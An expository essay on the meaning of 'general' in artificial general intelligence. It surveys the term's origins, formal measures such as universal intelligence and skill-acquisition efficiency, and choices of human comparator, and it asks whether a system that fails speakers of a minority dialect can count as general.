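# What "general" means in artificial general intelligence, and whether a system that fails some groups of people can be called general

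## What "general" means in artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for artificial intelligence (AI) whose abilities are at least as broad as a human's. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does a single kind of work, such as playing chess or diagnosing disease. Generality here means the breadth of what a system can do or learn to do, not how well it does any one thing. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of AGI or a test for it. When OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive spoke of AGI as having arrived in September 2026, neither gave a definition or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

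Most definitions of artificial general intelligence specify tasks and a standard of performance, but few specify whose requests the system has to handle. A system may answer a question correctly for one person and fail to understand the same question from another. Whether that failure makes the system less general depends partly on what "general" means, and researchers have used the word in several senses since they first applied it to AI.

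### Origin of the term

Historians of the term usually date its earliest use to 1997. That year Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote about future arms races in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and can take the place of human intelligence at almost any stage of industrial or military work. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace one in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analyzing intelligence data or planning a battle. The definition includes people only as the workers and officers being replaced, and none of them need the machine to understand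 them.

Gubrud's phrase did not spread, and the name used today came from a book title. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were collecting chapters on machines that could think as broadly as people, under the working title "Real AI". In an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel said he found this title too provocative because narrow AI is "also real AI in its own sense". The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for roughly the same goal. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel gives two drawbacks of that label: its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the makers of a chess program as good as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds.

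Goertzel emailed friends to ask for a better name, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In the AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, however, Goertzel credits either Legg or another contributor, Peter Voss. He learned of Gubrud's paper only after the book had appeared. The aim itself dates from the start of AI research in the 1950s. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* also dates the term to the mid-20th century, but the earliest use that Goertzel and Gubrud document is from 1997.

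In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin loosely described AGI as systems that have some self-understanding and control over themselves, can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", and can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created. They admitted that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term". They also rejected the term "human-level intelligence" because human competence varies too much from task to task to set a usable standard for machines unlike humans.

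They contrast this with narrow AI. The book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, lists chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and mathematical theorem-proving as narrow specialties. AI systems now prove famous conjectures, and a present-day model that reasons across all of mathematics is much broader than the programs Pennachin and Goertzel had in mind, which worked only in particular sorts of logic. But in their usage, skill in mathematics alone would still not have made a system general.

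The contrast was also part of a dispute among researchers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term appealed to people who thought the field had lost sight of its original goal after successes like Deep Blue's. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, heard it as "a pejorative" implying that some of her colleagues were doing meaningful work while others were wasting their time on limited problems, some of which later helped the whole field. "General" has thus conveyed status as well as described systems, which helps explain why people argue so hard over who may use it.

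### Three senses of "general"

Goertzel and Pennachin's preface combines two meanings of "general", solving many kinds of problems and learning to solve new ones. The link with psychology adds a third. Writers often switch between these meanings without saying so.

In one sense, a system is general if it can do many different kinds of things. A chatbot that drafts a contract, translates a recipe and finds the error in a program is far more general than a pocket calculator, even if the calculator is better at arithmetic. Musser makes the same comparison in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* to show that a system's breadth is separate from its level of skill. Calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

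**Learning new tasks.** A system is general in this sense if it can acquire new abilities. The General Problem Solver, an early program that broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals, could solve the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Pennachin and Goertzel said these were not really general problems, because "there is no learning involved".

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. From this pattern, psychologists infer a statistical factor they call the general factor, or g. For example, a pupil who scores high on a vocabulary test is more likely than most to score well on a puzzle made of shapes. According to Goertzel, the name AGI was appealing partly because it echoed g.

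A system with a long list of fixed routines can cover many tasks without learning, while a small child can do little but has a remarkable capacity to learn more. Much of the present disagreement over whether AGI exists comes from this difference between coverage and learning. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues mainly from coverage. He told Musser that AGI came with language, because predicting text demands so much knowledge of the world that the range of possible requests to the model becomes "open-ended". Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, judges intelligence by learning. He objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first, and would learn and reason better from much less.

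One test of learning is ARC-AGI-3, an interactive benchmark from the organization ARC Prize. The system enters an unfamiliar environment with no instructions in words and has to work out both the goal and the rules. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize warns against treating even a full score as proof of AGI. The caution is reasonable because learning the rules of a small artificial world is a different kind of learning from, for example, picking up an unfamiliar way of speaking.

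Unlike the other two senses, the g factor describes a population. It comes from correlations among the scores of many people, so a single machine does not have a g in the way that it has a list of skills. Its influence on talk about AI is mostly indirect. Among humans, one impressive result is fair evidence of others, so an observer who sees a machine pass the bar exam may assume that it has the rest of a lawyer's competence. Mitchell warns that a machine's score on a human exam does not mean that it can do what a person with that score could do. Whether g is a real cause of anything in humans is also disputed, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that attempts to find an equivalent in AI systems face the same dispute.

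None of these senses requires a system that can do everything. Goertzel holds that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general. The closest theoretical example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which would need infinite computing power. Pennachin and Goertzel thought human intelligence "not all that general" either. Most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further, arguing in Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial, because different abilities can work against each other. Anyone who wants to keep the word "general" has to accept that a general system may fail at some things and explain which failures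 matter.

### A system that solves mathematics and cannot follow a dialect

A system could solve problems in research mathematics but fail to understand a speaker of a minority dialect. The mathematical ability is realistic, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of exceptionally difficult problems. But a woman who asks the system aloud, in her dialect, whether her landlord may keep her deposit might be misunderstood and get an answer about something else. Her neighbor might ask the same question in the standard variety of the language and get correct advice. Is this system general with a defect, or is it not general?

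There is a good case for calling the system "general with a defect". The neighbor's answer shows that it can do the legal reasoning, and that the failure is only in how the question reaches that reasoning. Musser notes that people who lose language to brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, and it would be odd to call their intelligence narrow. If every gap disqualified a system, nothing would be general, including humans.

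The opposing argument begins with the size of the gap. A narrow system such as a chess program cannot do most tasks for anyone, whereas the dialect failure shuts some people out whatever the task. The woman cannot get help with her deposit, and by voice she cannot get help with a recipe or a bus timetable either, so it makes little difference to her how many tasks the system can do for her neighbor. A definition that mentions only tasks misses this failure because it does not consider whom the system works for.

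The three senses of "general" do not settle whether a system that fails some groups of people is general. In the coverage sense, the answer depends on whether answering a spoken question about a deposit counts as one task or as a separate task in each dialect. In the learning sense, it depends on whether the system could learn the dialect and how much exposure it would need. The g factor does not help, because psychologists calculate it across tests and do not take into account who is asking.

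### The five parts of a generality claim

Anyone who calls a system general has taken a position, openly or not, on five things.

- The tasks: what the system has to do or learn to do. According to Science News, common definitions have shrunk from anything a human can do, including making coffee, to what a human can do at a computer, and then to the "economically valuable" part of that. If conversation with strangers is not on the list, the dialect failure cannot count.
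- The comparator: the human or humans whose performance serves as the standard. An adult from another region might not follow the woman either. Her sister would.
- The people served: those whose requests the system has to handle. This could mean paying customers, everyone who speaks a major language, or everyone.
- The combination rule: the rule that turns many scores into one verdict. If a system answers correctly 95% of the time for nine groups of equal size and 40% of the time for a tenth, its average is 89.5% and its lowest score is 40%.
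- The declarer: the party that announces the verdict, which might be the company selling the system, an outside tester or the people who use it.

The early definitions specify only some of these. Gubrud gave tasks (industrial and military operations), a comparator (the human brain) and something close to a combination rule, since the system had to be usable in "essentially any" phase of the work. He didn't say whom the system should serve or who would judge whether it qualified. Goertzel and Pennachin asked for "a variety" of problems without saying how many, deliberately avoided a human standard, and left the rest open. These omissions weren't careless at the time, because no system was close enough to general intelligence for the details to matter.

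Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that such choices can never be purely technical. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. A definition of AGI therefore always rests on some view of what is valuable, and to whom. They seem right that choosing a definition involves values, but once someone has fixed the tasks, the comparator, the people and the rule, whether a system meets them is a question of fact.

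### Three kinds of group failure

The people served are the least familiar item on the list and need some vocabulary. A user group is a set of people who share a trait that affects how they deal with a system, such as language, dialect, disability, education or communication style. A group failure is a markedly worse result for one user group than for others on the same underlying task. It can arise at three points in an exchange:

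- Intake failure: the system does not correctly take in what the person says, writes or signs, as with the woman and her deposit.
- Response failure: the system understands the question but answers worse, or refuses, because of who seems to be asking.
- Use failure: the system could give the right answer, but the person cannot obtain it, follow it or act on it.

Each kind of failure bears differently on whether a system is "general". An intake failure looks most like a missing ability, comparable to not knowing a language. A response failure cannot be a simple lack of knowledge, since the system gives someone else a better answer. With a use failure, it may be unclear whether the system lacks anything. For example, an answer that a lawyer would call complete and correct may leave a tenant with no idea what to do next.

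## General over which tasks: the formal definitions

Several researchers have tried to define general intelligence mathematically. Each definition covers a collection of tasks and gives every task a weight, which determines how much failing that task lowers the score. The two best known are universal intelligence, from 2007, and skill-acquisition efficiency, from 2019. Neither formula represents the user separately from the task, so a group of users affects the score only through the tasks its members bring and the weights of those tasks.

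### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Hutter wanted a single scale for measuring the intelligence of any system, from a fly to a machine-learning algorithm. They started from informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, which they summed up as an ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments".

In their mathematics, an agent (the system under test) sends an action to an environment at each step. The environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent has to work out its goal from the rewards, as a dog learns a trick from treats, because a machine might not understand a goal stated in language. The environment therefore contains the goal, the standard of success and everything else outside the agent, including any person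 the agent deals with.

One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, and the coins and the rules are the environment. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

An agent's value in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter then combine the values from every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter set the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although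 a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations should be rewarded for it on average, so simple environments get more weight.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A trillion zeros in a row have a low K, since a short program can print them, while a random string of the same length has a very high one. An environment μ gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so every additional bit halves the weight, and ten additional bits divide it by 1,024. The universal intelligence of an agent π is the weighted sum:

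Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all environments μ

The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does extremely well in one environment, whose weight is small, and badly in nearly all the others. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a human would do, since much of the human brain specializes in processing information from the senses.

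No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore looked for a workable estimate. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting them. This objection has some force for anyone interested in users, because a short description may make an environment a good test of reasoning but has nothing to do with how much the task matters to them.

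### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A calculation that takes one command in one language may take fifty lines in another. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", a universal computer that can run any program, and someone has to choose that machine.

The choice of reference machine can greatly change the weights. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of the translator. But because K is in the exponent of the weights, a translator only 20 bits long can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change which of two agents scores higher, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

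Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is almost no limit to how much the choice of weights can affect an agent's score. Their main tool is a mixing rule. Shrinking all the weights in a valid set by the same factor and giving the freed weight to any one environment produces another valid set. They imagine an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings nothing. If this environment gets 99.9% of the weight, every agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999 and every agent that makes the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

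For any version of AIXI, there are weights under which it scores close to zero while the best agents score close to 1. And for any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there are weights that bring its score arbitrarily close to the top. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter helped to invent the measure.

The best defense of the formula is that these weights are contrived. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind them unnatural, and a sensible evaluator would not use one. But it is hard to define a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the method does not produce a stable ranking. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose the standard machine. The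 proofs therefore show that the formula cannot rank agents until someone chooses a machine, and that the formula does not justify that choice. They don't show that every ranking of agents is arbitrary.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher whose ARC puzzles led to the ARC-AGI tests, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. He argues that a developer can produce skill by building knowledge into a system or by giving it unlimited training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

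Chollet's measure is the efficiency with which a system gains new skills. Simplified, each task contributes:

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- Value is a number that the evaluator assigns to the task, and it can be zero.
- Skill is the level of performance that the system reaches after training.
- Generalization difficulty, between 0 and 1, is how far a good solution in the test has to differ from the simplest solution that worked in training.
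- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before it started.
- Experience is the relevant new information that it received while learning.

The full formula also accounts for how likely each course of training is, then averages the contributions over the chosen tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. Suppose two systems know equally little about a new board game and reach the same standard, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. The first is more intelligent by this measure, although they would score the same on a skill test.

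The value term is openly subjective. An evaluator who wants to measure human-like intelligence gives high values to tasks that matter to humans and zero to the rest. Legg and Hutter described their own measure as in no way centered on humans. Chollet replies that a human frame of reference is necessary, because people can only choose and assess tasks in terms of their own concerns.

He also argues that human abilities are general "only in a limited sense", and compares the mind with the body. Human bodies evolved to run on the savanna. They can also climb Everest and swim across lakes, but they cannot survive on Venus. Similarly, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but bad at finding the longest. They solve two-dimensional packing puzzles well, three-dimensional ones much less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Chollet attributes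 this to the brain's evolved machinery for navigating flat surfaces.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet also wants tests to be free of bias against groups of test-takers, so he recommends that they avoid language and other learned knowledge. This is fairer to the humans and machines being tested, but a test without language cannot reveal that a system misunderstands some users' dialect.

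### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both definitions have to favor some tasks over others, because all learning methods do equally well on average when every possible problem gets the same weight. This result is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

For example, a system that has studied some labeled photographs might have to label four new ones "cat" or "dog". There are 16 possible sets of correct labels. If all 16 are equally likely, whatever the earlier photographs showed, then any set of guesses will get two right on average, so studying those photographs gives the system no advantage over guessing at random.

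The theorem depends entirely on the very strange assumption of equal likelihood. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that under this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky rather than a green one tomorrow. The real world has patterns, and learners can exploit them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the built-in tendencies of neural networks suit that structure well. Legg and Hutter had already answered that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they do not weight all environments equally.

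The theorem shows that no method beats all others when every conceivable problem counts equally, so any useful definition of generality must assume something about which problems are likely or important. The theorem still allows for a single system that handles all the problems people actually have.

The theorem is also no excuse for failing a group of people. A dialect has many regularities and shares many of them with the standard variety, so the theorem doesn't rule out one system learning both. It does suggest that a learner's assumptions have to fit its problems. A developer who trains and tunes a system mainly on the standard variety may build in assumptions that fit the dialect badly.

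### Generality relative to a task distribution

In *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), Angshul Majumdar argues that a system can count as AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a measure of performance and a resource budget. He lists nine conditions. The simplest is breadth, which requires the system to reach a set standard on all but a small share of the tasks drawn from the distribution. Other conditions cover learning within a task, transfer from old tasks to new ones, and robustness when a task changes slightly.

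Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the distribution of tasks used to judge it. The proof considers any system that does better on one task than on another, with the standard for AGI set between its two scores. The system qualifies if the distribution consists entirely of the first task and fails if it consists entirely of the second. Majumdar infers that "this system is AGI" is undefined, rather than false, when no distribution is named.

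The strongest reply is to accept the proof but dispute how much it weakens claims of generality. Nobody would propose a distribution with a single task in it, and Majumdar allows a claim to cover a class of distributions instead of just one. For example, a developer could assert that a system meets the standard for every mix of dialects among its users. That would be a definite claim that testers could try to refute.

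Majumdar also says that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy AGI status. But for the breadth condition, the proof works only for changes larger than the share of failures the condition tolerates. If the condition tolerates 5% failures and a system fails on 1% of tasks, the system still meets the condition after any change that moves at most 4% of the distribution's weight.

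Another of Majumdar's theorems can also be used to support the other side. For a finite list of tasks, the lowest average that any distribution can produce equals the system's lowest score on a single task. A system that scores at least 0.8 on every listed task will average at least 0.8 however the tasks are weighted. Majumdar rejects such worst-case standards because adding one perverse task to the list can ruin the score. Using the lowest score avoids the need to choose weights, but not the need to choose which tasks to list.

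In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping the word "intelligence" from AI evaluation and keeping "generality", which they define as a system's expected performance across a task environment Q. They found that models' scores on ARC-AGI correlated little with their results on LMArena, where people choose between chatbots' answers. They also imagine three engineers who build robots to play sports. The first prepares only for handball and badminton, and the resulting robot cannot play polo. The second looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" but cannot find one that serves all three games. The third aims at good performance across all three and succeeds.

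But the successful engineer knew that polo was in Q. If Q had contained only handball and badminton, that robot might have failed at polo too. Dhar and colleagues ask evaluators for a "diverse and representative" sample of tasks, which leaves open whose tasks the sample should represent. Their definition improves on a vague claim of intelligence by making the dependence on Q explicit, but it doesn't help evaluators choose Q.

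An average can hide important differences, since one system might fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest, so they also add a second measure based on how success falls as tasks become harder. It favors systems that complete every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it over systems with scattered successes. As written, the measure also rises when a system can do less. A system that completes every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder scores about eleven times as high as one that completes every task up to difficulty 10. The measure captures how regular a system's performance is, so it needs to be paired with a separate measure of how much the system can do. It also sorts tasks by difficulty, not by user, so it would not show if the failures at each level all affected one group of people.

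### The claim that humans are not general

Some researchers would give up the word "general" altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. According to the paper, people define generality by what humans can do and then use humans as the model of it. Its main example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who is weak compared with an ordinary chess program. He seems good only because people compare him with other people.

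Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied to an earlier version of this argument in December 2025. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

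That is true, but it is weak evidence about generality. Most possible problems have no pattern to find and can't be described more briefly than by listing every answer, and hardly anyone would want them solved. The Carlsen example is weak for a different reason, which is that it concerns how well people play chess rather than how many things they can learn. Someone who learns chess, law and cooking is still broadly capable, even if a machine is better at all three.

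Goldfeder and colleagues argue that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, though they expect the objection that this is only a quarrel about words. If developers aim only to match humans, they may neglect useful things that humans cannot do. This concern is reasonable whether or not humans are general.

They also reject both formal definitions. They call Chollet's inconsistent because it uses "general" for something he admits is limited. They consider Legg and Hutter's unachievable because finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave almost nothing for each. The second criticism does not account for the definition's weights, which become so small for complex tasks that an agent can earn nearly all of the available score from a finite number of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score, but their proof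 relies on a table of memorized actions that could be far too large to build.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they measure by how fast a system learns new tasks. Their formal definition requires a system that can learn to exceed humans at "any task humans can do", which includes understanding a minority dialect, since its speakers do so. Their summary mentions only "anything important that we can do", and they leave others to decide what is important, so under that wording the dialect counts only if someone judges it important.

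### One question in two dialects

To see how the weights work, we can compare two environments in which the woman asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit. The law, the facts and the standard for a good answer are the same in both, and the only difference is whether she uses the standard variety or her dialect. In Legg and Hutter's terms, her words are the observation, and the reward depends on whether she gets correct advice. She is part of the environment, just as the coins are in the guessing game.

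Suppose that System A scores 0.95 in the standard environment and 0.20 in the dialect one, while System B scores 0.90 in both. Suppose also that the reference machine happens to have the standard vocabulary built in, so the dialect environment takes ten more bits to describe. (A real dialect would probably need far more.) The dialect environment then has 1/1,024 the weight of the standard one. The first row below gives each system's total if these are the only two environments and their weights add up to 1. The other rows use the same scores with different weights.

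| Weight of the dialect environment | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.1% (dialect ten bits longer) | 0.949 | 0.900 |
| 5% | 0.913 | 0.900 |
| 50% | 0.575 | 0.900 |
| About 99.9% (standard variety ten bits longer) | 0.201 | 0.900 |

System A has the higher overall score whenever the dialect has less than one-fifteenth of the weight. In the first row, raising its dialect score from 0.20 to 0.95 would add less than 0.001 to its overall score. The last row uses a machine with the dialect's vocabulary built in. The difference comes from the machine, so neither variety has to be simpler than the other.

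In the complete formula, which includes all the environments, both conversations would have almost no weight, because any program that simulates a person asking about a lease is very long. A system could fail every human user and directly lose very little of its score. A defender of the measure could say that a system with a very high score must be an excellent learner and would soon learn the dialect. That is plausible if the woman keeps talking and the system can detect when it has failed her. If she gives up after one wrong answer, it has little to learn from.

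In Chollet's formalism, the user figures in two parts of a task. One part generates the situations the system faces, which here are her questions as she words them, and the other scores the system's responses. An evaluator who treats the two dialects as separate tasks can give the second a value of zero, which removes it from the scope. The evaluator could instead define a single task in which 5% of the questions are in the second dialect. Chollet normally defines skill as an average, so System A would score 0.913, and with a threshold of 0.90 the evaluator could call the task solved. He notes that one could use the minimum instead, in which case System A would fail.

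The dialect might count for little in Chollet's formula even if it is given a high value. A system that knows the standard variety may already have most of what it needs for the dialect. Its priors for that task would then be high and the generalization difficulty low, so whether it learns the dialect would have little effect on its score.

For Dhar and colleagues, the dialect's weight is its share of Q. Under Majumdar's breadth condition, a system can fail a small group completely and still qualify. If the condition allows failure on 5% of tasks and speakers of the dialect bring 4% of all tasks, the system can fail all of theirs as long as it succeeds on nearly all the others.

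Majumdar's robustness condition could avoid this problem. It uses a list of permitted changes to a task, such as paraphrases, and requires that each change leave the system's score nearly as high on almost all tasks. An evaluator could add "the same request, spoken in this dialect" to the list. If System A did as badly on other requests in the dialect as on the one about the deposit, it would fail the condition however few people speak the dialect, because the condition applies to each change separately. The evaluator would still have to know that the dialect exists and think to include it.

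## Human-level compared with which humans

Definitions of AGI usually take human performance as their standard, but people differ widely in what they can do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions and notes that a familiar one, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, leaves open the question "which people?". The choice of people determines how hard the standard is to meet. It also affects whom the system has to understand, because the people used for comparison know only some languages and dialects.

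### The average person

*Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the average American, using education and literacy as measures of human ability. According to its census figures, 37% of Americans aged 25 and over had at least a bachelor's degree in 2022, so the typical adult did not. But education levels are a poor guide to how well someone handles an unfamiliar problem, and using them favors language models, which were trained on far more textbook material than any student has read.

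If "average" means the median, about half of all people meet that standard on any one task. For skills that few people have, the standard drops to zero. Most people speak no Welsh, so a system that knows no Welsh is as good at it as the median person. By the same reasoning, a system that cannot understand the woman asking about her deposit does no worse than most people.

One remedy is to compare the system with an average person who has had suitable training, such as a month of practice. Someone who already knew the standard variety would probably follow much of the woman's dialect after a month among its speakers. This comparison is more demanding and tests the ability to learn as well as existing skill.

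### Skilled adults

Morris and colleagues, all of them at Google DeepMind, grade systems by comparing them with people who are already good at the task. They rate narrow and general systems on the same scale:

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
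| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

A general system qualifies for a level if it performs at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. From Level 2 up, the percentiles are based only on adults who have the relevant skill. For example, evaluators would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

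In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd defends this kind of comparison group, arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not randomly selected people. He also notes that the 2025 update of the framework still rates AI as "emerging". But that rating dates from September 2023 and covers systems such as Llama 2, so it shouldn't be used to judge current models.

By definition, about half of the adults skilled at a task fall below the Competent standard for it. If the tasks include professional work, hardly anyone could meet the standard for most of them, since a good translator is rarely also a good tax accountant.

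This comparator can set a very strict standard for how well a system serves a group of users. If understanding the woman's dialect counts as a separate task, the skilled adults are the people who speak it, so the system has to understand her as well as her sister would. But the system only has to pass most tasks, so it could fail this one and still meet the standard. Morris and colleagues expect that after enough testing, any undiscovered failures will be "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant". That may be true of failures scattered at random, but a failure to understand a dialect can look atypical to testers who don't speak it, even though its speakers run into it every time they use the system.

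Morris and colleagues recognize that a system may perform worse for ordinary users than for experts. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but say that in practice it may be only Competent, since most users find it too hard to write prompts that get the best results. The Expert rating stands because they judge a system by its potential rather than its deployment. They also want tests to approximate real use, which conflicts with judging by potential when a system works well only for people who can write good prompts.

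### An educated adult

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a broader comparison group. They would test systems on ten mental faculties, such as attention, memory and social cognition, and rank them against a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school diploma. They limit the sample this way because real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people usually develop in adulthood and through schooling. By 2022 census figures, this rule would exclude about 9% of US adults aged 25 and over, and it would exclude a larger share wherever fewer people finish school.

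A representative sample makes the test-takers diverse but does not change who asks the questions. If the sample includes speakers of a minority dialect, their scores help set the human standard, but the system never has to understand those speakers. Burnell and colleagues say that mastery of one language is enough to demonstrate reading or listening comprehension. They count additional languages as knowledge and the ability to pick up a new one as learning. A system that does not know the dialect could therefore get full marks for comprehension, though it might lose marks for learning if it could not pick up the dialect after plenty of exposure.

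*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Here "well-educated" means highly proficient in everything the paper tests, rather than holding a degree. Full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and multivariate calculus. Full marks in one part of reasoning require a score at or above the 90th percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of finding the missing piece in patterns of shapes.

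Many university graduates would fail at least one of these requirements, so the comparison is with an ideal student who has forgotten nothing and has no weak subject. Even that student might speak only the standard variety of one language, so a system could match them without understanding people who speak differently.

### Humanity taken together

The most demanding comparison is with all of humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining superintelligence as an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such a system would have to beat the best chess player at chess and the best chemist at chemistry. Similarly, a system at Level 5 in the framework of Morris and colleagues outperforms all humans on a wide range of tasks.

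Beating the best individual in every field is still easier than beating people who work together, because a laboratory or a company can do things that none of its members could do alone. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish human-level AI from economy-level AI for this reason. They say that AGI should match a well-educated individual, not a "superhuman aggregate" of what all such individuals know.

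No single human meets a collective standard. It is also the only one of these comparators that includes every user group from the start, because humanity as a whole speaks every living language and dialect. A system that could not understand the woman would fail at something thousands of her neighbors can do. But Bostrom's wording leaves some room for such gaps, since "virtually all" allows exceptions and "of interest" does not specify whose interest counts.

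### The objection that most people would fail

Critics of demanding definitions argue that a definition of general intelligence is bad if most humans fail it, because humans are the standard example of general intelligence. They object mainly to the requirement that an AGI be able to do anything that any human can do. Since some humans are geniuses, this requires genius in every field at once. People then call AGI a human-level milestone and conclude that it is far away, because present systems fall short of a level that almost no human reaches.

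Definitions that do not require genius can have the same problem. In one of the profiles Burnell and colleagues describe, a system scores above the human median on all ten faculties. Few people would do so. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all ten. People's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, so the true share is larger. But if the scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, still only one person in 11 would qualify.

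Defenders of high standards reply that the discoveries and dangers people associate with AGI come from abilities most humans lack. They argue that if the term covered any system as capable as an average person, readers of the older warnings about AGI would misunderstand the term. The critics answer that those warnings were mostly about superintelligence, which already has its own name.

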